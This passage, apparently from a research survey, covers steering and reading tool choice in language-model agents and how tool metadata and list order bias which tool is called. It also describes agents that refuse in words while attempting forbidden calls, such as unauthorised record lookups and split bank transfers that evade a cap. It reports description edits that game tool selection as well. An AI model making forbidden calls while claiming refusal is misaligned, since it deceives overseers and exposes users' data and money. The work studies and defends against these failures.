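| Qwen3-1.7B | 69 | 60 | 37 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71 | 77 | 50 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77 | 70 | 77 | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78 | 60 | 37 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73 | 57 | 47 | 23 |
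| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 60 | 57 | 27 |

Without steering, these models named the target in at most 3% of the pairs of invented tools. The success rates for real interfaces are slightly too high, because the test requests were also used to compute the vectors or were near-copies of requests that were. With newly worded requests, success across the three real lists was between 31% and 53% for the eight models with at least 4 billion parameters.

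On the invented tools, success rises with size in both the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. This doesn't mean that small models lack the relevant directions. In a separate test with 20 pairs, scored only on the first token of the name, raising $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 2 took Gemma 3 1B from 45% to 100% and Qwen3-0.6B from 50% to 100%. Most of the small models apparently just need a stronger push. (The exception is Gemma 3 270M, which no strength could steer.)

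Changing which example request was left out of the vectors shifted the success rate by up to 19 percentage points, nearly the whole gap between Gemma 3 4B and 27B. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a steering vector's success often depends more on its dataset than on the model. Model family also matters, since Qwen3-1.7B did better than the larger Gemma 3 4B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the real interfaces, the success rate has no steady trend with model size above 4 billion parameters.

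Steering refusal showed the opposite trend in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which found weaker effects in larger chat versions of Llama 2. The fitted curve puts the peak effect at about 0.21 for 7 billion parameters, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion, so nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models. The curve has three free parameters, so it would fit almost any three falling points. Neither study supports a general rule about size and steering.

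### Four names that begin with "get"

The scores on the invented tools level off at 78% mainly because of how the test steers the models. In the main test, the researchers steer at the last layer and only at the last token of the prompt. The model uses the last layer's output only to score the next token, so the edit can change the first token of the tool's name, but the model writes the rest of the name from an unedited prompt.

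Four of the 15 tools are called `get_weather`, `get_news`, `get_stock_price` and `get_directions`, and all four names begin with the token `get`. Steering a weather request towards `get_news` raises the score of `get`, which the model was already about to write, so it still writes `get_weather`.

It is possible to count how many switches this rules out. Fifteen tools give $15 \times 14 = 210$ ordered pairs. The $4 \times 3 = 12$ pairs within the `get` group cannot switch. Each of the other 11 tools has four pairs that lead into the group, but steering towards any of the four produces the same first token and therefore the same finished name. At most one of those four pairs can succeed, so each of the 11 tools loses three:

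$$210 - 12 - 11 \times 3 = 165$$

The limit assumes that a model answering a weather request always completes `get` as `get_weather`, and likewise for the other three. This assumption held in all eight models with at least 4 billion parameters.

Steering switched 163 of the 210 pairs in each of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-14B, and 161 in Qwen3-8B. All three were close to the limit of 165 pairs (78.6%), so the test can't show whether one is easier to steer than another. When Wu and colleagues renamed the tools so that every name had its own first token, success rose from 56% to 89% in Gemma 3 4B, from 71% to 90% in Qwen3-4B and from 60% to 77% in Llama-3.1-8B.

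Tool names that start with the same word also account for most of the drop in steering success on long tool lists. On these three models, success fell from 63–75% with 15 tools to 20–25% with 150. In at least 90% of the failures, the model began with the target's first word but finished with another tool's name. On ToolBench, the tools come from five domains of three tools each, and the names within a domain share their first token. A direction built only from domain averages succeeded and failed on exactly the same pairs as the tool-specific direction, and steering between two tools in the same domain never worked.

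Scoring only the first token of the tool name can hide all of this. Under that rule, the eight larger models score 81–100% on the 15 invented tools. An earlier abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reported 93–100% for models with at least 4 billion parameters, well above the 56–78% that these models score when the full name must be correct.

Steering can separate tools with similar names if it acts where the names diverge. The researchers wrote `get_` into the answer, then built the steering vectors and applied them at that point. At the last layer, this switched the tool choice in 31 to 36 of 36 trials within the `get` group, depending on the model.

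### Does steering only raise the score of a name?

A model computes each token's logit from the last hidden state and that token's row of the output matrix. Moving the hidden state along the row for `translate` raises the logit of `translate`, regardless of what the model has computed about the request. If the difference between two tool vectors changes the model's choice only because it points partly along such a row, it reveals no more about how the model chooses than typing the tool's name would.

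Wu and colleagues tested this by steering with an "output direction", the difference between the rows for the first tokens of the two names. They compared it with the ordinary steering direction at eight depths, giving both the same length. They also removed the part of the steering direction that lies along the output direction and stretched the rest back to full length. The table shows successful switches at the last layer and at the middle layer that the researchers chose because the steering direction had its largest lead there:

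| Model | Layer | Steering direction | Output direction | Steering direction without output part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 | 92 | 22 | 93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33 (last) | 119 | 136 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 | 125 | 49 | 113 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35 (last) | 150 | 165 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 53 | 9 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 (last) | 125 | 159 | 0 |

The counts are out of 210 pairs, or 198 for the output direction, which doesn't exist for the 12 pairs within the `get` group.

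At the last layer, steering works entirely by raising the score of the tool's name. The output direction works better there than the steering direction, and steering fails almost completely when the output part is removed. In the middle layers, the output direction works much worse than the steering direction, and removing it from the steering direction changes little, so the steering direction must affect something that later layers use to produce the name. Choosing the layer where the steering direction has the largest lead exaggerates that lead, but the steering direction also did better at these layers when the researchers held out other requests.

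It is less clear what the steering affects. When the researchers replaced the tool names with synonyms and steered at the middle layers with the old vectors, the models wrote the target tool's new name in 44, 13 and 27 of 210 pairs (in the order of the table). They did so in 2, 1 and 4 pairs when steered with random directions, and in 126, 132 and 60 when steered with vectors rebuilt with the new names. So some of the direction relates to what the tool is for, but much of it is tied to the name. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a similar problem with function vectors. When the researchers kept a task fixed but changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't change to match them.

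### Reading the request or the choice?

A tool vector can also predict which tool a request needs. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of requests with lists of functions to choose from, picking the nearest vector found the right tool for 61–82% of requests in four base models, but those models wrote the right name only 2–10% of the time. The earlier abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* suggested that pretraining forms the representation of the tool and instruction tuning later connects it to the output. This would resemble the instruction vectors in OLMo-2, which exist before tuning but don't yet select a circuit.

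A control in the current version makes that explanation hard to defend. Wu and colleagues gave the same requests to a sentence encoder, a small model that turns texts into vectors, with similar meanings close together. The encoder received only the request, without the tool list or the language model's hidden states. It identified the right tool for 81% of requests, about as many as the best base model. The three tuned models' hidden states identified the right tool for 53–74%, even though these models wrote the right name for at least 90%.

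The MetaTool benchmark has ten similar tools per request, so it should be harder to solve from the topic alone. The encoder scored 75%, compared with 72% for Gemma 3 4B's hidden states, 43% for Qwen3-4B's and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B's. On the 330 requests whose wording was closest to the description of a wrong tool, the encoder scored 52% and the hidden states scored 31–50%.

The main risk in reading an agent's choice before it acts is mistaking the topic of the request for the model's decision. Requests about the weather resemble each other in almost any representation of text, so high accuracy at finding the correct tool is not evidence that the reading has found the decision.

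To separate the two, the researchers showed each model the same MetaTool request with the tools in two different orders and looked only at cases where the reordering changed the model's answer. A prediction based only on the request and the set of tools would match each answer equally often. A reading of the model's choice should match the answer the model gave under the order being tested more often than its answer under the other order.

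For Gemma 3 4B, the last-layer reading matched the answer from the same order 172 times and the answer from the other order 75 times. For Qwen3-4B, the counts were 76 and 76. For Llama-3.1-8B, they were 92 and 80, which did not meet the criterion the researchers set in advance. No model met the criterion at the middle layers.

After seeing these results, the researchers tried reading the hidden state slightly later, after the opening of the answer. Qwen3-4B then met the criterion at its middle layer, with 128 matches against 77, but Llama-3.1-8B still failed. The evidence that tool vectors can be used to read the model's own choice is good for Gemma 3 4B, depends on where the hidden state is read for Qwen3-4B, and is missing for Llama-3.1-8B. Steering works in all three models, so vectors that can change a choice can't necessarily be used to read it.

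*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) examines 198 BFCL requests on which three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters picked the wrong tool. In 80% of these cases, the model's attention was highest on the right tool's description, compared with 21% expected by chance. Moving the right tool to the top of the list fixed 18% of the failures, while steering the hidden state towards the right tool fixed 91%. Chen concludes that the models find the right tool but then fail to pick it.

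The steering result is weaker than it sounds because the method has to know the right answer in advance. Attention to the right description could also reflect only its similarity to the request, as with the sentence encoder. Many of the failures came from how Chen scored the models. Comparing the probabilities of the candidate names gave the right tool 78% of the time, but the models named the right one 93% of the time when they wrote their calls freely.

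### Using one model's vectors in another

Wu and colleagues also swapped tool vectors between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B and measured how well each version's tool choice could be read with the other's vectors. At two middle layers, the swapped vectors were 78–93% as accurate as the model's own. At the last layer, the instruction-tuned version's vectors were only 54% as accurate in the base version. Both versions used the same plain prompt format in these tests, and the vectors transferred much less well when each version used its own format.

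This fits the pattern for facts and truthfulness, where what a base model represents mostly survives tuning. But the result concerns only reading, so it may largely reflect that both versions represent the meaning of a request similarly. Steering with each version's own vectors worked less well before tuning. In Gemma 3 4B, it switched 57 of 210 pairs in the base version and 118 in the tuned one. The gap was smaller in Gemma 3 27B, where steering switched 130 pairs before tuning and 163 after.

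Between families, the transfer failed completely. A steering vector from Gemma switched no calls in Qwen. That was to be expected, because the researchers inserted the raw vector without aligning the two models' hidden states. A fairer test would first learn a translation between the two sets of hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this for truthfulness and sentiment, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They ran neutral text through two models, A and B, and fitted a matrix $M$ that predicts B's hidden states from A's, apart from a constant. A steering direction $\delta$ then carries over as

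$$\delta_B = M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A$$

Probes need a matrix fitted in the other direction. Translated probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the researchers' own criteria. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found a smaller loss with a translation that only rotates or reflects the space. Its translated vectors scored 5.6 points lower than a model's own vectors on its measure of steering. Nobody has tried this with tool vectors, so it is still unknown whether Gemma's could work in Qwen. The procedure for making the vectors does work in all three model families.

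### Detecting wrong calls

If a request is almost equally close to two tool vectors, the model may be more likely to pick the wrong tool. Wu and colleagues used the gap between the two highest similarities to predict wrong calls on BFCL. In three models, a random wrong call had a smaller gap than a random correct one 74% to 79% of the time (an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79).

Most of this apparent skill comes from how the benchmark is built. Some BFCL tools have no example requests, so the researchers made vectors for those tools from their descriptions. When only one tool on a list has examples, its vector tends to stand out and the gap is wide. Models almost never make mistakes on those lists. A rule that uses no information from the model and only checks whether at least two tools have examples reaches an AUROC of 0.72–0.75. On lists that pass this check, the gap scores only 0.51–0.63. Each model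 made only 10 to 19 errors, so all these figures are imprecise.

MetaTool has examples for every tool, and each model made over 250 errors on it. The gap scored 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.53 for Qwen3-4B and 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B. A simpler signal, the difference in probability between the first tokens of the two most likely tool names, scored 0.70, 0.76 and 0.80 respectively. On this evidence, a developer gains little by looking inside the model, at least with the gap as the researchers first defined it. Reading the gap at a middle layer after the model had begun its answer raised Qwen3-4B's score to 0.83, but the researchers chose that reading after seeing the results.

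A warning also doesn't show which tool would be right. When the researchers took the 10% of BFCL calls with the smallest gaps and switched each to the tool with the nearest vector, they corrected one of Gemma 3 4B's calls and made 19 correct ones wrong.

They tried a similar replacement in live conversations, on 20 airline tasks from τ-bench. Whenever the model called a tool other than the one with the nearest vector, the program substituted the nearest tool, unless the arguments didn't fit it. Across five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the change in completed tasks ranged from a drop of 30 percentage points (Gemma 3 12B, from 11 tasks to 5) to a gain of 5. None of the changes was statistically significant, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out serious harm. Chen had a similar result with a method that picks tools by attention, which raised accuracy by 12 points on single BFCL requests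 but lowered it by 27 points on scripted multi-step airline tasks.

Steering held up better than reading when conversations got longer. In stored τ-bench conversations, where the model had to continue from one particular tool call, adding the difference between two tool vectors changed which tool the model picked in 31–43% of calls. Wu and colleagues did not check whether those conversations would still have ended well, and they added no vectors in the live airline tasks.

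## How tool descriptions, parameters and list order sway the choice

Steering a model's choice of tool through its internals requires access to its weights, but anyone who publishes a tool can influence the choice through the description they write. Many applications now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets independent providers offer their tools to any model, so one prompt may list several tools that do the same job. Researchers can study the effect of descriptions in production models too, since they only have to change the prompt and count how often the model calls each tool.

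### The order of answer options

An older finding suggests that the order of a tool list will matter. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions, comparing each model's accuracy under the most and least favourable orders of the options. The gap ranged from 13 to about 75 percentage points and was smaller for GPT-4 on every set. An ordinary shuffle would change accuracy much less, because the researchers used the right answers to choose the orders. They suggested that position matters when a model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right.

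Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested whether 20 models favour an option's position in the list or the letter that labels it. Moving every right answer to A raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 30 billion parameters from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving every right answer to D lowered it to 41.2%. For GPT-3.5, they grouped questions by the letter of the right answer and compared accuracy between the groups. The standard deviation was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of the bias came from the letters. The remaining bias varied irregularly between models, and the overall bias showed no consistent pattern across sizes of the same family.

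Tool lists may be prone to position bias even though they have no answer letters. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions put the right answer first more often when they left out the letters.

In later models, the order of options matters more when the model has little else to base its choice on. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options on a law school admission test and found no significant change in accuracy for any of eight reasoning models. Six of them scored above 90%, so there were few questions on which order could have affected the answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, hid the questions of a Ukrainian judges' exam and showed only the options. Llama 3.1 8B answered A, the first of four options, on 92% of the items. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*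 (2026) uses different courses of action in a crisis as options, and Claude's choices were spread almost evenly across the five positions, with 19 to 22% in each.

### Editing one of two identical tools

When two tools do the same job, a model has little basis for choosing between them. Unlike answer options, tools have descriptions with structured fields as well as prose, written by competing providers who may each gain from being chosen. The choice of tool also determines whose code runs and who receives the user's data.

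Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took requests from BFCL that need a single tool and gave each model two copies of that tool. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 made a correct call to the first copy in 80.2% of cases and to the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76.7% and 0%. The preference for the first copy appeared in both a production model and a small open one.

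They then edited one copy's description and ran every case in both orders. For each model, the table gives the number of correct calls to the edited copy divided by the number to the original. Where they tried several wordings, it gives either the range of results or the result for the wording that worked best across both models.

| Kind of edit | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive claims about quality or priority | 7.5 | 7.8 |
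| Claim that the tool is maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Longer description | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Well-known names | 1.1–1.4 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Popularity figures | 1.1–1.3 | 1.0 |
| Several edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Assertive claims and the combined edit had similar effects on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Maintenance claims affected the two models differently, and well-known names, popularity figures and longer text affected only GPT-4.1. Testing Qwen2.5-7B alone would have suggested that editing descriptions can sway a model's choice of tool, but it would have missed several edits that work on GPT-4.1.

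Faghih and colleagues extended the comparison to ten models, and assertive claims worked in all of them. Maintenance claims worked best in the OpenAI models, while usage examples worked best in most of the open models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. This split could reflect the developer rather than the size, because all the production models came from OpenAI and many of the open ones share base models or training data.

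Effects of wording can also fail to carry over to newer models. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested an existing method for clarifying descriptions, with prompts tuned on ChatGPT and Vicuna-30B. With GPT-4.1, the rewritten descriptions worked less well than the originals. Guo and colleagues' own method raised success on multi-step requests by 11.1 points, so there are also legitimate reasons to edit a description.

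### Choosing among real providers

In *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the tools are real web services. The researchers assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each service came first once. Their measure of bias is the distance from an even split:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{5}\right|$$

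The result measures bias towards particular providers when $P_i$ is the share of calls that go to service $i$, and bias towards places in the list when $P_i$ is the share that go to position $i$. Both measures range from 0 for an even split to 0.8 for a model that always makes the same choice.

All seven models in the main comparison were biased, but in different ways. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.50 for position bias and 0.25 for provider bias, while Qwen3-235B scored 0.17 and 0.33. In a separate comparison of Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, the larger models had a lower average of the two scores. Large models can still favor some providers, however. Qwen3-235B had the lowest average of the seven because it was less affected by position, but its provider bias was the same as that of GPT-4.1 mini.

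The newer models from five developers mostly favoured the same providers, so this preference carries over better than many of the findings about description edits. Pretraining may partly explain the preference. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on text full of references to one service, that service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

The researchers also replaced parts of the tools' metadata with random text. Scrambling the tool descriptions shifted choices more than scrambling the names, and scrambling only the parameter descriptions mattered least. Parameters may still affect the choice more than this result suggests, because the researchers never scrambled the parameters' names or structure. The models remained biased even when everything else was scrambled.

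### Changing one field at a time

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, varied the parameter schema directly. They had metadata for 367,174 MCP tools, and the 169 distinct records for tools named `send_email` used 78 different sets of parameters. They drew on such variation to build tools for five tasks: sending an email, checking the weather, placing an order, opening a GitHub issue (a report of a problem), and opening a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to the code).

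Each trial offered two, three or five tools that could all do the job. Apart from an arbitrary two-letter suffix, the tools differed in only one of four fields: server name, tool name, description or parameter schema. The researchers compared common names and schemas with rarer ones. They also compared a description that briefly stated what the tool does against one that also explained its parameters. They wrote 50 requests per task and rotated the list so that each tool appeared equally often in each position.

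The five models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in all of them except Gemini, where they set it to the minimum.

### Separating wording from position

To separate the effect of a field from the effect of position, Li and colleagues used a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for analysing choices among alternatives. Each tool gets a score, and the probability of choosing it depends on its score relative to the others:

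$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{\beta x_i + \gamma_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j + \gamma_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if tool $i$ has the common or fuller version of the field and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of that version, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of being in position $i$ rather than last. The three fields that stay the same add equally to every score, so they cancel.

Suppose there are two tools, the wording effect $\beta$ is 1.5 and the first position is worth 1.0. If the tool with the better wording comes first, it scores 2.5 and its rival scores 0:

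$$\frac{e^{2.5}}{e^{2.5} + e^{0}} = \frac{12.18}{13.18} \approx 0.92$$

If it comes second, it scores 1.5 and its rival scores 1.0:

$$\frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5} + e^{1.0}} = \frac{4.48}{7.20} \approx 0.62$$

The model therefore chooses the better-worded tool 92% of the time when it is listed first and 62% when it is listed second. If each tool is listed first in half the trials, the average is 77%. Calculating the wording effect from that average, without accounting for position, gives about 1.2 instead of 1.5. Balancing the order stops position from favouring either wording, but the raw rate still understates the wording effect.

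A very strong position effect can hide the wording effect almost completely. If the position effect were 6 instead of 1, the better-worded tool would be chosen more than 99.9% of the time when listed first and about 1% when listed second. The average would be close to 50%, as if the wording made no difference. When a model picks the first tool in every trial, the data can't show how large $\beta$ is.

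### Schemas had the largest effects

With three tools on the list, Li and colleagues estimated the effect of each field 30 times, once for each model on each task, counting pull requests as two tasks because the requests came in two formats. For schemas, two estimates had no finite value because the model always chose the common form. Of the other 28, 23 were clearly different from zero, and 22 of those favoured the common form. The median size of the 23 was 3.82, which multiplies the odds of choosing a tool by about 46. For server names, the median clear effect was 1.48, which multiplies the odds by about 4. Tool names had a clear effect in only 6 of 29 estimates.

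Most models favoured tools that list each input as a separate parameter over tools that bundle the inputs into one object. For GitHub issues, all five models chose a tool with separate parameters in at least 93% of trials. Every model favoured a tool with separate `owner` and `repo` parameters when the request named the owner and the repository separately, but this preference weakened in every model, and reversed in Qwen, when the request gave the two as a single path.

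Li and colleagues tested two email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient parameter. When one tool used `to` and the other used `recipient_id`, the models chose the second tool in only 1 to 10% of trials. Changing `recipient_id` to `receiver` raised that to 35 to 51%, close to an even split. The word `receiver` never appeared in the requests, so a parameter name doesn't need to match the user's words for models to choose the tool. The researchers suggest that `recipient_id` implies an internal identifier, while the user has supplied an email address. Most of the preference disappeared when they gave the corresponding parameters of both tools the same explanation.

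On that reading, the models are making a reasonable guess about which tool will accept the input. This also limits the claim that schemas matter most, which applies to the edits the researchers tested. Parameter changes and description changes have no common unit of comparison, and replacing `to` with `receiver` is a schema change with little effect. The researchers used only one model from each developer, so the study can't show how the effects change with size.

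Fuller descriptions helped in 21 of 30 estimates and never clearly hurt, but these are averages, and a description that increases a tool's calls in one list may reduce them in another. In the email task, the fuller description had an effect of 3.50 on Gemini when one of the three tools had it, and −1.83 when two did. The logit model assumes the same $\beta$ whatever the other tools look like, which is clearly wrong here.

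### When names are all that differ

A tool's position in the list mattered most when the tools differed only in name. Given three tools for opening GitHub issues, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen chose the first in 79 to 96% of trials. Given two tools for placing an order, all five models chose the first in at least 92% of trials.

The multiple-choice finding therefore carries over in one respect, since order still matters when content leaves the choice open. The cause is probably at least partly different, because Zheng and colleagues traced most of the original bias to the letters that label the answer options, and tool lists don't have those letters.

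The position a model favours varies between models and can change even within one model. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave several models two neutral listings for the same kind of tool. DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI models chose the first in 80 to 97% of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 21%. In Li and colleagues' order task, the same Claude model chose the first tool every time unless the schemas differed. Wang's comparison was exploratory, and the two studies used different prompts and tools, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. To find out which position an agent favours, a developer has to test it with the agent's own prompt.

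### When only one tool can do the job

In the tests described so far, every tool could do what the user asked. Li and colleagues also gave models a choice between two email tools, only one of which had an optional `cc` parameter for sending a copy to someone else. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose the first tool in 81 to 100% of trials. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose the tool with `cc` every time, even when it was listed second.

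When a task required sending a copy and the tool with `cc` also used the misleading parameter name `recipient_id`, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek chose that tool in only 53 to 67% of trials. In the rest, they called a tool that couldn't send the copy. Guessing from parameter names is reasonable when two tools are equivalent, but it can make an agent fail when only one of them can do the task.

Praise in a tool's description can have a similar effect. In a preregistered study of two small production models, Wang found that praise with no checkable content raised a tool's share of calls by 44 percentage points in GPT-5.4 nano and 43 in GPT-5.4 mini. A verifiable specification raised the share about as much as a single superlative did.

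Wang then praised a tool unsuited to the request. If the tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it. If its numeric limit was too low, such as 5 search results when the user needed 15, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51%. On two of nano's four tasks, mini's wrong choices rose from 0% to 21%. Nano also averaged about 51% on those two tasks, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain the difference between the models. Praise swayed nano and mini almost equally when both tools could do the job, but it swayed nano more when the praised tool's limit was too low.

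Presenting the limits as structured fields and removing the praise raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. With the praise removed but the limits still in ordinary prose, nano chose correctly 84% of the time, so the fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of praise.

To reduce this bias, Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a separate, smaller model list the tools that can handle the request and a program pick one at random. This remedy doesn't depend on how providers write their tool descriptions. For GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the average bias score from 0.38 to 0.09. In a test with known answers, the smaller model almost never included an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice also removes preferences that may be useful, such as avoiding a tool whose parameters look wrong for the input.

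## Refusing in words and refraining in action

Developers test much of a model's safety in conversation by sending it harmful requests and counting how often it refuses. An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable, for example by calling a tool that opens a patient's file or moves money. Predicting an agent's behaviour from a conversation score therefore assumes that the result transfers when the model stays the same but its input and output both change.

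### A refusal and a forbidden call in one trial

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six large models in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Each model had four or five simulated tools and received requests for data or actions that its role didn't permit, many of them adversarially framed. They ran every request under three system prompts: a neutral one, one instructing the model to check authorisation before calling a tool, and one encouraging it to use tools freely.

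A program scored each trial twice. One rule checked whether the model had attempted a forbidden call. The other looked for a refusal in its final message, and for personal data that shouldn't be there. A trial is a "GAP" case if the message refuses and reveals no personal data, but the model attempted at least one forbidden call. The table gives percentages of trials under the neutral, safety and tool-encouraging prompts, in that order:

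| Model | No forbidden call | GAP cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 / 95 / 74 | 2 / 1 / 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 / 73 / 16 | 21 / 7 / 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 / 57 / 24 | 4 / 5 / 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 / 38 / 50 | 4 / 7 / 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 / 64 / 25 | 8 / 6 / 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 / 60 / 15 | 7 / 4 / 8 |

A low GAP rate doesn't mean a model is safe, because a model that never refuses scores zero. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is a more useful measure. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, it is 79% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Claude.

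The refusal comes after all the tool calls, so some models may have looked up a record, seen what it was and declined to pass it on. That is still an unauthorised lookup, but it isn't the same as refusing a request while carrying it out. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gives better evidence on this point. In seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, 33.6% of the calls made for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn, which suggests that the models weren't reacting to what the tool returned.

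The simulated tools also return everything to anyone who asks. A model may expect a real tool to check permissions, and in one trace Claude's reasoning relied on the tools' own access controls to do so.

Claude made no tool call in 74% of neutral trials. In trials with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time, so Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools. But in most of the fields, any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden, so looking only at trials with a call leaves mostly failures. Making no call is the right response to an illegitimate request, and it would be a fault only if Claude also avoided tools when the request was legitimate.

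The study shows that an agent's words and actions can disagree. Because every trial included tools, it doesn't show what the same model would have done without them.

### The same prompts with and without tools

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) made that comparison with Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. Each model worked for a simulated bank that capped each transfer at 1,000 dollars and forbade splitting payments to get around the cap. The requests were non-adversarial and came in a plain version and four harder ones. Each was tested without tools, with tools that let forbidden transfers through, and with tools that blocked them.

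With tools, Llama attempted or completed a forbidden transfer in 12 to 85% of trials and Mistral in 0 to 76%, depending on the version. On the plain version, the rates were 63% for Llama and 0% for Mistral.

Yu and colleagues describe this as a sharp rise from perfect compliance, but a model without tools cannot make a transfer, so its rate is zero by design. The closest equivalent is how often the model's text alone broke the policy. Averaged over the five versions, Llama's rate was 0% for text alone and 57% with tools. Mistral's was about 8% for text alone and 35% with tools, though in one version it was 18% for both. The gap is still large on average, but Mistral's text was not perfectly compliant.

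They also report that, in one version, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of trials when the bank blocked them but completed them in only 41% when it didn't. They conclude that looking only at outcomes misses many attempts. But 41% is exactly half of 82%, so the gap may come from using different denominators. Each mode had 50 trials, and 41 violations in each would be 82% of one mode's 50 trials but 41% of the combined 100. In that case, the two modes had the same violation rate.

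### What else changes when tools are added

Adding tools makes the prompt longer, introduces new instructions and changes the kind of output required. Yu and colleagues kept the request, the policy and the system instructions the same with and without tools, but they did not match prompt length or output format, and they scored the two settings by different rules.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched chat and tool-use versions of 384 harmful requests. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10 to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The tool-use versions also named particular tools, so the researchers acknowledge that the change in wording may explain some of the gap.

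Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, separated more of these factors. With the requests unchanged, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 58% of harmful ones as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. To find the cause, they took the refusal direction from chat prompts and measured how well it told harmful requests from harmless ones as they added parts of the agent's prompt:

| Prompt for Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC |
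|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 |
| Chat, padded to the agent prompt's length | 0.916 |
| Chat, role description | 0.933 |
| Chat, role description, tool-use instructions | 0.891 |
| The same with tool descriptions | 0.740 |
| The same with tool descriptions as plain text | 0.885 |
| The same with tool descriptions in nonsense words | 0.776 |

Most of the drop comes from the structured format of the tool descriptions, and little comes from length. Replacing the descriptions with plain text of the same meaning largely removes the drop, but replacing them with nonsense in the same format doesn't. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. These results come from reading hidden states, but Pan and colleagues also steered Llama against the difference between the two formats, which raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and reduced harmful calls from 95% to 45%.

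They then built a safeguard in which the model judges a request before acting on it. Comparing versions of that check shows whether the format also matters in production models. These are the refusal rates on harmful requests:

| Model | No check | Check with structured descriptions | Check with plain-text descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
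| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |

In the two small models, plain text accounts for most of the improvement. In the production models, most of the improvement comes from the check itself, and plain text adds 9 points in one and takes away 9 in the other, GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini still handled more requests correctly overall with plain text, so it must have done better on the harmless ones. Results from the small models alone would have suggested that the format was the main cause in every model.

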